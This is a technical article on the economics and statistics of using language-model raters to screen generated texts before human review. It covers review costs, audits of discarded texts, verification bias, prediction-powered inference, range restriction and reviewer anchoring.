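The formula assumes that the owner can always generate more texts. Some pools are fixed, such as the captions that authors wrote for published papers or the questions that one book can support. The money for generating them has already been spent, so c_G no longer affects the decision. The owner instead has to decide how much one more good text is worth.

Each score band then has its own price. These are the prices for the 200 captions, with reviews at $1:

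| Score | Captions | Good captions | Review cost per good caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38 | 30 | $1.27 |
| 4 | 62 | 50 | $1.24 |
| 3 | 40 | 15 | $2.67 |
| 2 | 29 | 4 | $7.25 |
| 1 | 31 | 1 | $31.00 |

An owner who would pay $5 for another good caption should have people read every caption that scored 3 or more. If the owner would pay $50, people should read the whole pool, so there is no need to use the rater.

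If the owner needs a fixed number of good captions, reviewers can start with the highest scores and stop when they have enough. To find 90, they would read all the 5s and 4s, which contain 80 good captions, and about 27 of the 3s, for a total of about 127. In random order they would have to read about 180. Reviewers discard no caption until they meet the target, so they can't fall short because a cut-off was too strict.

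The author-written captions in the SciCap competition were a fixed pool. If 50 of the 231 that GPT-4 discarded were good, the organisers would have needed an average of 4.6 reviews to find each one, compared with 1.7 for each caption they accepted from the rest. They needed only a high-quality subset, so it was reasonable not to review the discarded captions. Someone who wanted every usable caption might have reviewed those too.

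### Paying for the calibration sample

The owner also has to pay for the labelled sample that sets the cut-off. At the prices above, with cheap generation, it costs $204 to generate, rate and review 200 captions. A cut-off of 4 saves 28.8 cents per generated caption, which is the right side of the condition minus the left. If the labels have no other use, the savings cover the $204 after about 710 more captions. A cut-off of 3 saves 24 cents per caption, so it takes about 850. For a project that needs only a few hundred captions, it would be cheaper to review everything.

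The labels usually have another use. If the same reviewers apply the same standard as in the main review, the 100 good captions in the sample go straight into the final data. They cost $2.02 each, the same as without a filter, so the only extra expense is $2 for the ratings, which the filter recovers within ten captions. The calibration is therefore worth designing as the first batch of the real review.

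The sample costs more if several people label each text, or if the owner wants a tight limit on wrong discards. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) used 250 human-labelled texts per task to test and adjust its GPT-4 prompts. Across its 14 tasks, the class of interest made up 16.2% of the texts on average, so a sample of 250 would contain about 40 such texts. If those 40 were the good outputs and a filter discarded none of them, its true wrong-discard rate could still be as high as 7%.

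Checking the filter after launch adds an ongoing cost. With a cut-off of 4, having people review a random 5% of the discarded captions would raise the cost per good caption from $1.30 to about $1.35, even after counting the good ones they recover.

### What people charge to review a text

The price of a human judgement varies far more than the price of a model's rating. Hsu and colleagues paid PhD students $20 an hour to rank 60 captions in 30 to 60 minutes, which is 17 to 33 cents per caption. They paid undergraduates $15 for every 30 captions, or 50 cents per caption, for simpler labels. The study cost over $3,300 in total, or about 92 cents per caption for two judgements.

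Detailed checks of long texts cost much more. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) spent over $30,000 checking 2,025 summaries for *UniSumEval*, about $15 each. Three crowd workers checked each of 8,133 summary sentences for factual errors and judged 2,673 candidate key facts from the sources. Workers then compared the confirmed facts with the summary sentences, a total of 101,013 pairs. An accept-or-reject decision would be far cheaper, so $15 is closer to an upper limit for c_H than to a typical value.

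Short, simple texts are at the other end. Pangakis and Wolken estimated that a trained assistant on $15 an hour would take 45 seconds to label a tweet, which comes to $187 for 1,000 tweets. Having three crowd workers label each tweet would cost $124 for the same 1,000.

These averages can mislead an owner who has several texts written from the same source. The sources in *UniSumEval* averaged 2,092 words and the summaries 133, with nine summaries per source. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer needs about 8.4 minutes to read the source and 4.8 minutes to read all nine summaries. If the filter discards half of each source's summaries, the reviewer still has to read the source, so reading time falls by only 18%. The formula predicts a saving of 50% because it counts the cost of each review separately. The saving is larger when there is one text per source, or when the filter removes all the texts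 for some sources.

This may also explain why the PhD students' rankings were cheaper per caption than the undergraduates' labels. The PhD students compared six captions for each chart, so they had to understand it only once.

### What a rater costs

In September 2023, He, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 label every sentence segment in 200 paper abstracts by its role, such as background or method (*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, 2024). Ten runs over the data cost $122.08, so a single run cost about 6 cents per abstract. One crowd worker cost 42 cents per abstract, including the platform's fee. GPT-4's labels were 83.6% accurate, compared with 81.5% for the best crowd pipeline.

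The number of texts in each request can change the price as much as the choice of model. Pangakis and Wolken put the cost of labelling 1,000 tweets with GPT-4 at $15, but estimated $8,990 for 6.2 million tweets, or $1.45 per 1,000. The larger job sent ten tweets with each copy of the instructions, while the $15 figure seems to be based on one tweet per request. Putting several texts in a request spreads the cost of the instructions, but the model may then score each text relative to the others.

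Prices have since fallen sharply. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists a batch service that returns results later at half the standard price. Screening can nearly always wait, so the batch service is the better choice. In batch, Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 5 costs $1 and $5. The job that He and colleagues ran used 2.5 million input tokens and 0.8 million output tokens, which would cost about $6.40 with Sonnet 5 in batch.

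Newer models don't cost more than older ones, and the smallest model has become much cheaper. Anthropic charges the same standard input price for Sonnet 5.5 as for Sonnet 5, $2 per million tokens. Morph's *Anthropic API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026), a software company's summary of Anthropic's prices, lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens before the batch discount.

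To see what these prices mean for a filter, suppose that a model rates 10,000 summaries of the average length in *UniSumEval*. With about 175 words of instructions, each prompt has 2,400 words. That is about 3,200 tokens for Haiku 4.5. Claude models since version 4.7 split the same text into about 30% more tokens, so the prompt has about 4,160 for the others. The reply that contains the score takes about 20 tokens. If the model reasons first, it might write another 1,000 tokens, which providers bill as output:

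| Rater | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Score only | With 1,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, batch | $0.05 / $0.25 | $2 | $5 |
| Haiku 4.5, batch | $0.50 / $2.50 | $17 | $42 |
| Sonnet 5, batch | $1 / $5 | $43 | $93 |
| Fable 5.2, standard price | $8 / $40 | $341 | $741 |

Reasoning more than doubles most of these bills, even though it is much shorter than the prompt, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

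When several summaries share a source, *prompt caching* can cut the input cost. The provider stores the start of a prompt and charges much less for that text when a later request begins with it. For Sonnet 5 in batch, storing text costs $1.25 per million tokens and reusing it costs $0.10. With nine summaries per source, the input cost for 10,000 ratings could fall from about $42 to $14, as long as the prompt puts the source before the summary and every later request reuses the stored copy.

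A person who reads one source and one summary at 250 words a minute takes about nine minutes, which costs $2.23 at $15 an hour, or about $22,000 for 10,000 summaries. The most expensive rater in the table costs 3% of that. In most projects, whether screening saves money therefore depends on how many good texts the filter rejects and how many bad ones it passes, not on the rater's fee.

A stronger rater can be worth its price if it passes fewer bad summaries on to reviewers. Suppose half of the summaries are good and both models keep the same share of the good ones. Fable 5.2 with reasoning costs about 7 cents more per summary than Haiku 5.5. The savings would cover this if its false-pass rate were about 7 percentage points lower, because each point saves about 1.1 cents of reviewing per summary. An owner can check whether it is by scoring the calibration sample with both models.

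Rating can become expensive when a method uses many calls per text. Nie and colleagues' two-step proof check used about 187,000 tokens per solution on one benchmark. At Sonnet 5's batch prices, that would cost between $0.19 and $0.94, depending on how many of the tokens were output. This is cheap compared with paying an expert for an hour to check a proof, but it is as much as some people charge to judge a caption.

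### Skipping the good texts instead

A filter can also work the other way, with people reviewing the texts that are probably bad and skipping those that are probably good. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested this on data from a yearly competition between translation systems. They compared 13 English-to-German translations of the same 207 short passages, 12 by machines and one by people. GEMBA, an error finder built on GPT-4, marked suspected errors. Professional translators then corrected the marks and scored each passage from 0 to 100.

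GEMBA found no errors in 23.8% of the passages. In 88% of these, the translators didn't add any either, and such passages scored 95 on average. Zouhar and colleagues calculated the effect of not reviewing the passages in which GEMBA found no errors. Only one pair of systems changed order when they gave all of these passages a score of 100, and only one pair did when they instead dropped the passages in which GEMBA found no errors for most systems. Skipping them would save almost 25% of the budget, or about 52 passages per system.

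The 88% is probably somewhat too high. To check that the translators were paying attention, Zouhar and colleagues garbled parts of some translations and left those parts unmarked. The translators marked only 71% of these, so they probably missed some real errors too. Seeing GEMBA's marks doesn't seem to have made them careless, because translators working without them caught only 56%.

A bigger problem for a competition is that GEMBA may miss more errors from some systems than from others. It ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, and Zouhar and colleagues warn that the method favours systems built on the same model as the error finder. If GEMBA misses GPT-4's typical mistakes, a rule that gives unmarked passages 100 will give flawed translations perfect scores. Zouhar and colleagues suggest using two different models to find errors.

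Which texts to filter out depends on what the owner needs from the reviewers. Someone collecting good captions gains nothing from reading bad ones, so the filter should discard the probable failures. Someone measuring a system's quality, or correcting texts that will all be published, needs to see the errors, so reviewers should skip the probable successes. The usual filter's more serious mistake is discarding a good text, while the reverse filter's is letting a bad text go out unread.

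As generators improve and more captions are good, the usual filter saves less and the reverse filter saves more. In the 200-caption example, an owner using the reverse filter could accept the 38 captions that scored 5 without review. This would save $36 after the rater's fee but let in 8 bad captions, so it would be worthwhile only if each bad caption did less than $4.50 of damage. If 90% of the captions were good, the same rule would save about $33 for every bad caption it let in.

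But when good texts are common, the few remaining errors may be the ones that the rater can't see. *UniSumEval* has the data to test this, because Claude 2.1 first labelled every summary sentence as containing an error or not, and the crowd workers then confirmed or corrected its labels. Workers found errors in only 2.59% of the sentences that Claude had passed. If they had skipped those sentences, they would have saved 92% of the checking. The small percentage hides many errors, though, because Claude had passed most of the sentences. These figures come from the paper's counts of individual judgements:

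| Who wrote the summaries | Real errors that Claude flagged | Real errors that Claude passed | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older summarising models | 774 | 62 | 7% |
| Open language models | 696 | 287 | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 | 193 | 229 | 54% |
| All | 1,663 | 578 | 26% |

In the summaries by the strongest models, a reverse filter would have missed more than half of the errors that people confirmed. The true share missed could be higher, since the workers saw Claude's label and reasoning before they judged each sentence. Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to subtler errors in the stronger models' summaries. Current models should catch more errors than Claude 2.1, which dates from 2023, but they will also be checking text from better models.

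The harm from missed errors depends on how the owner uses the results. In the translation study, missed errors hardly changed the ranking of the systems, because each score was an average over 207 passages. An owner who publishes every summary doesn't have the benefit of averaging, and should look at the share of errors missed rather than the 2.59%.

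## What does screening do to the data that people label?

Screening changes the mix of texts that people see, so a figure calculated from their labels describes the texts that passed the filter, not all the generated text. Researchers can correct most of this bias by having people also read a random sample of the rejected texts.

### Verification bias

In the 200-caption example, a cut-off of 3 sends 140 captions to the reviewers, who accept 95 of them, or 68%. Only 5 of the 60 discarded captions were good, so 50% of all the model's captions are good. A researcher who applied the 68% to the whole pool would be assuming that the filter discards good captions at the same rate as bad ones.

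Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*, and Begg and Greenes proposed a correction for it in 1983. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer, so they learn little about the cancers that the blood test misses. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients who have a scan:

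| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. Scaling up to all the patients gives about 67 cancers among those with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the scan caught only about 57%.

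Some figures are still correct when people label only the captions that passed the filter. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that if only the test result decides who gets checked, the share of positive results that are correct stays unbiased. Likewise, 68% is the right figure for the captions that passed the filter. The filter's error rates, however, can't be estimated from these labels alone. Because every caption the reviewers saw had passed, the labels would give a retention of good outputs (s) of 100% and a false-pass rate (f) of 100%, whatever the filter did.

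### How an audit of discards repairs the estimate

Suppose the pool has 2,000 captions with the same mix. The filter keeps 1,400, of which the reviewers accept 950, and discards 600. The reviewers then read a random 60 of the discards and accept 5 of them (8.3%). Weighting each group by its size gives

share of good captions = 0.70 × 67.9% + 0.30 × 8.3% = 50%

This is Begg and Greenes's correction, which *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes as applying the rates found among the checked cases to the unchecked ones. The same weighting gives the error rates, as it does for the question filter that Cho and Lee checked. It estimates that 50 of the 600 discarded captions are good, so s is 0.95 and f is 0.45.

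The right size for an audit depends on which figure the researcher needs. The table shows 95% ranges for the same pool when one in 12 of the audited discards turns out to be good:

| Discards read | Good ones found | Share of good captions in the pool | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 48–59% | 80–100% |
| 60 | 5 | 48–53% | 90–98% |
| 120 | 10 | 49–52% | 91–97% |
| 240 | 20 | 49–51% | 93–97% |

Sixty captions are enough to estimate the overall quality here because people have already read the other 70% of the pool. Retention is harder to estimate, especially when the filter discards most of the pool, because each audited text then represents many others. In Cronin and Vickers's example, each biopsy in the normal group represents ten patients. If those 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, and if they had found none, it would have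 been 100%. Cronin and Vickers also cite a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases, though a single missed case would have lowered the figure to about 70%.

Lawyers who use software to search company files for evidence have the same problem. They call the share of relevant documents in the unread pile *elusion*, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that a sample of 2,399 documents estimates it with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. But a small error in elusion can produce a large error in s. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) warns that samples of 385 or even 2,400 give only a coarse estimate of the share of relevant documents found. Suppose a filter keeps 10,000 texts, of which 8,000 are good, and discards 90,000. If an audit of 385 discards finds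 eight good ones, s could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%.

A screening model may wrongly discard many papers even if an audit finds no mistakes. In *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026) used a language model to screen titles and abstracts for a review. They checked 90 of its high-confidence rejections, found no mistakes and calculated an upper bound of about 4% on the miss rate. If the model made 2,000 such rejections, up to about 80 relevant papers could be missing, compared with 577 in the final collection.

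Reviewers shouldn't know which texts the screen discarded. Grossman and Cormack argue that if the people checking a sample know how the documents were previously coded, nobody can put a limit on the error. The simplest precaution is to shuffle the audited discards into the ordinary review queue, without scores.

### What unread texts can hide

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) worked out how much a partial audit can establish about a large set of model outputs. They first considered what we can conclude from the labels without assuming anything about the unread texts. In the 200-caption example, the 60 unread discards could all be bad or all be good, so between 95 and 155 of the captions (47.5% to 77.5%) are good. Reading 24 of the discards and accepting two would narrow this range to between 48.5% and 66.5%. A random sample is much more informative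 because it also gives evidence about the texts that nobody read.

Choi and colleagues then tested *stratified sampling*, which divides the outputs into bands, takes a random sample from each and weights the results by the size of the band. They used GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro and formed the bands from the confidence that the model reported for each answer. The confidence figures were often wrong, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because people check a random sample in every band. The answers were already known, so the researchers could simulate each audit 5,000 times. With 200 labels, these were the typical errors in the estimated accuracy, which was really 80.5%:

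| How the 200 labels were divided | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Equally among the bands | 4.56 points |
| In proportion to the size of each band | 2.46 points |
| Ideal division, using the true answers | 2.41 points |

Dividing the labels equally worked badly because most answers were in a few large bands, which got too few labels. A plain random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so the wrong division is worse than not using bands.

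A filter's owner can use the rater's scores as the bands. In the pool of 2,000 captions, 310 of the discards scored 1 and 290 scored 2, with 10 good captions among the 1s and 40 among the 2s. For an audit of 60, the ideal division would be about 21 captions that scored 1 and 39 that scored 2. This reduces the standard error only from 21 good captions to 20 compared with a proportional division, so proportional division is a sensible default. For an owner who wants to do better, Choi and colleagues suggest reading ten texts per band first, then putting more labels where the verdicts are mixed and the band is large. The final estimate should count the first batch as it is and extrapolate only from the second, because pooling the two can introduce bias.

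### Estimating quality from the keep rate

A researcher who already knows s and f can estimate the share of good texts from the keep rate alone. Since q = ps + (1 − p)f, the base rate is

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. With a cut-off of 3, it gives (0.70 − 0.45)/(0.95 − 0.45) = 0.50, the true figure. If the filter kept 60% of the next batch, the estimate would be 30%, and it would require no new human labels.

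The estimate assumes that s and f stay the same, and small errors in them matter. If f were really 0.50, a keep rate of 70% would mean that 44% of the captions were good. Dividing by s − f also magnifies errors, so the estimate is very noisy when the filter barely separates good texts from bad ones.

Measuring s and f can take fewer human labels than measuring the quality of the outputs directly. According to Choi and colleagues, whether it does depends on the base rate and on how well the rater separates good texts from bad ones. If half of the texts are good and the rater makes both kinds of mistake equally often, it has to keep more than 85% of the good texts and fewer than 15% of the bad ones to save labels. With a cut-off of 3, calibrating the filter in the caption example would take about twice as many labels as a direct check. With a cut-off of 4, it would take 1.8 times as many.

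Real models rarely met the condition either. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, for 56 pairs. Only 6 pairs met the condition on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as a direct check. Accepting every answer would have been right about 80% of the time, so 84% is weak evidence that the judge can spot the wrong ones. GPT-5.5 did best when judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, which would have cut the number of labels by about 30%.

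The condition also favors the judge, because it treats the model's verdicts as free and unlimited and leaves out the cost of finding enough good and bad examples to label. When Choi and colleagues added the price of the verdicts, the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. However, the comparison covers a single set of outputs. Someone who reuses the same s and f for many batches from the same generator can spread the cost of the labels over those batches, as long as the rates don't change.

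The same formula can correct for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose they recognise 90% of good captions but also accept 5% of bad ones. Among the 600 discards, they would accept 45 of the 50 good captions and about 28 of the 550 bad ones, so a full audit would put the share of good captions at 12.1% instead of the true 8.3%. With these rates, the formula gives (0.121 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.083. The correction matters most for discards, where good texts are rare and a few wrong acceptances can outnumber them.

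### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* is a general method for combining many model scores with a few human labels. It takes the rater's average score over the whole pool and subtracts the average difference between the rater's scores and people's on a labelled random sample. For example, suppose a rater passes 66% of 10,000 captions. In a random sample of 200, it passes 70% and people accept 50%, so it is too generous by 20 points and the corrected estimate is 66 − 20 = 46%. A tuned version adjusts the human figure by only part of the difference between the rater's pass rates on the pool and the sample. With the error rates from the caption example, the best weight for that difference is about 0.6, so the estimate is 50 − 0.6 × 4 = 47.6%. The method works even if the rater is inaccurate, but a better rater gives a more precise estimate.

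Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared it with the Rogan–Gladen estimator and proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples. Their formulas give these standard errors for 10,000 captions, 200 of them labelled, when half are good and the rater uses a cut-off of 3:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.5 points |
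| Human labels only | 3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.3 points |
| Tuned version | 3.0 points |

The tuned version is worth about 80 extra human labels, a useful but modest gain. Using automatic scores this way predates language-model raters. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Saldías Fuentes, Foster and colleagues, 2022) combined stratified sampling with automatic metrics and cut the average error by up to 20% on the same labelling budget.

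The method doesn't remove verification bias if people label only the texts that passed. In the caption example, the rater accepts all of those texts and people accept 68% of them, so the correction would be 32 points instead of 20 and the estimate would fall to 38%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind assumes that sampling doesn't depend on earlier results. Whoever runs the filter therefore also needs labels for discarded texts, with the labels weighted to account for how often each group was sampled.

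### Why the rater looks worse on the kept texts

A rater's agreement with people usually falls when a researcher measures it only on the texts that passed the filter. The reason is *range restriction*. A correlation depends on how much the texts differ, and the filter has removed the texts that differed most from the good ones. These are the correlations between the rater's scores and the reviewers' verdicts in the 200-caption example:

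| Captions included | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.60 |
| Scored 3 or more | 0.34 |
| Scored 4 or more | −0.02 |

The scores are the same in all three rows. A researcher who saw only the last row might decide that the rater was useless and drop it, even though it had already removed 80 of the 100 bad captions.

Range restriction also occurs without a filter if nearly all the texts are good. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a model's scores for business advice with the average scores of 16 experts. The rank correlation was above 0.89 for two of the four qualities, but it wasn't statistically significant for how actionable the advice was, because both the model and the experts had scored almost everything near the top. Range restriction may also partly explain why raters and people agreed so weakly on captions from the strongest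 models.

A good result on the kept texts can also be misleading. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a small language model to flag the remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn advertisements. The model wrongly flagged less than 1% of the other jobs, so a researcher who checked only the flagged advertisements would have been satisfied. But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs, which the researcher could have discovered only by checking advertisements it hadn't flagged.

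### Which texts go missing

Farahat's study also shows that the texts a model misses can differ systematically from those it catches. The model tended to catch jobs that mentioned remote work at the top of a short advertisement and to miss those that mentioned it once in a long one. Long advertisements were usually for better-paid jobs, so the missed remote jobs paid about 8% more than the caught ones in comparable groups. As a result, the extra pay for remote work was about 9% when estimated from the model's labels, compared with a corrected figure of about 15%. When Farahat kept the number of missed jobs the same but chose them at random, about two thirds of the error disappeared.

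A caption filter could lose unusual texts in the same way without the loss being visible in s. Suppose that 10 of the 100 good captions describe rare kinds of chart, and that the filter wrongly discards five of these and no other good captions. Overall retention is still 95%, but half of the good captions for rare charts are gone.

Screening doesn't always cause this loss. *RAG-VisualRec* (2025) used a model to filter machine-written film descriptions, and the filter accepted 54% of those for the least-known films and about 39% of those for the others. The final set therefore covered obscure films, but the acceptance rates don't measure how varied the descriptions were.

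No one seems to have directly measured how much variety in wording or content a score-based filter removes from captions or summaries. We should expect some loss whenever the rater prefers a particular style, and the filter can't add variety back. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), which generated questions about German law, calls its model reviewer "strictly subtractive" for this reason. It gets variety by asking the generator for four levels of question, and the reviewer only removes flawed ones.

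An owner can look for this loss without new labels by comparing keep rates across chart types, topics or lengths. A low keep rate for one type may just mean that the generator writes bad captions for it, so the audit should include enough discards of that type to tell whether those captions were bad.

### When reviewers see the score

People tend to accept a suggestion they have already seen, an effect called *anchoring*. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured it in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 paid annotators, who chose themes for quotes from community conversations. Five people labelled each quote, and the majority decided. The majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested when annotators couldn't see the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI didn't remove the effect, and seeing the suggestions didn't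 make them faster.

Seeing GPT-4's suggestions changed the results that researchers would have reported. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The number of quotes labeled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The task was deliberately subjective, so the effect may be smaller when there is a clear right answer. The annotators also weren't experts.

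Anchoring can also occur on factual tasks, especially if disagreeing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct each figure they rejected accepted more wrong ones. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Reviewers who must explain rejections but not acceptances will probably let through more bad captions for the same reason.

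Marking suspected errors in a text carries a similar risk. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), translators revised earlier error marks, some of which the researchers had planted where there was no error. The median translator left 8.8% of the planted marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 13.5% for English–German, but one left 78.8%. Revising earlier marks still helped overall, since separate groups of translators agreed more closely after doing so. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, machine marks didn't seem to make translators careless, but translators gave lower scores when they saw the marks, perhaps because these drew their attention to faults.

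None of these experiments showed reviewers a pre-filter's score, so the size of that effect is unknown. Hiding the score adds no expense and also keeps the labels usable for checking the rater. If reviewers have seen the scores, their agreement with the rater partly measures how much the scores influenced them.

### Building a dataset and measuring a model

Someone who needs 1,000 good captions can tolerate most of this selection, as Cho and Lee did when they built their search benchmark. Good captions make up 68% of the reviewed set but only 50% of the whole pool, which doesn't matter here because the bad ones will be thrown away anyway.

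Training on a narrower selection of text can improve a model. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) trained small German language models on text chosen for qualities such as coherence and educational value. In one comparison, one model was trained on a selected set about 3.6 times, while another was trained once on the same amount of randomly chosen text. Three model raters scored the first model's answers 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on a scale of 1 to 10. People didn't score the answers, so the gain may partly reflect the model raters' preferences.

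Selection does more harm if the labels will train a new rater. Reviewers have labelled almost none of the worst captions, so the new rater won't learn to recognise them. Adding the discarded captions from the audit to the training data helps.

The kept texts alone aren't enough to measure a model's quality, or even to compare two models. Suppose 50% of one model's captions and 70% of another's are good, and the filter has the same error rates for both. After a cut-off of 3, reviewers would accept 68% and 83%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. With a cut-off of 4, it shrinks to 10. The filter can also make equally good models appear to differ. If half of each model's captions are good, but the filter passes 45% of one model's bad captions and only 20% of the other's, reviewers would accept 68% of the first model's captions and 83% of the second's.

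A benchmark combines the two uses. Its makers are building a dataset, so they can tolerate losing good questions, but other researchers will use it to measure models. If the filter tends to discard good questions because they are hard, every model will score higher than it would have on the full set, and the strongest models may lose much of their lead. To check for this, the makers can have people or a few models answer the good questions that the audit recovers, then compare the scores with those on the questions that passed.
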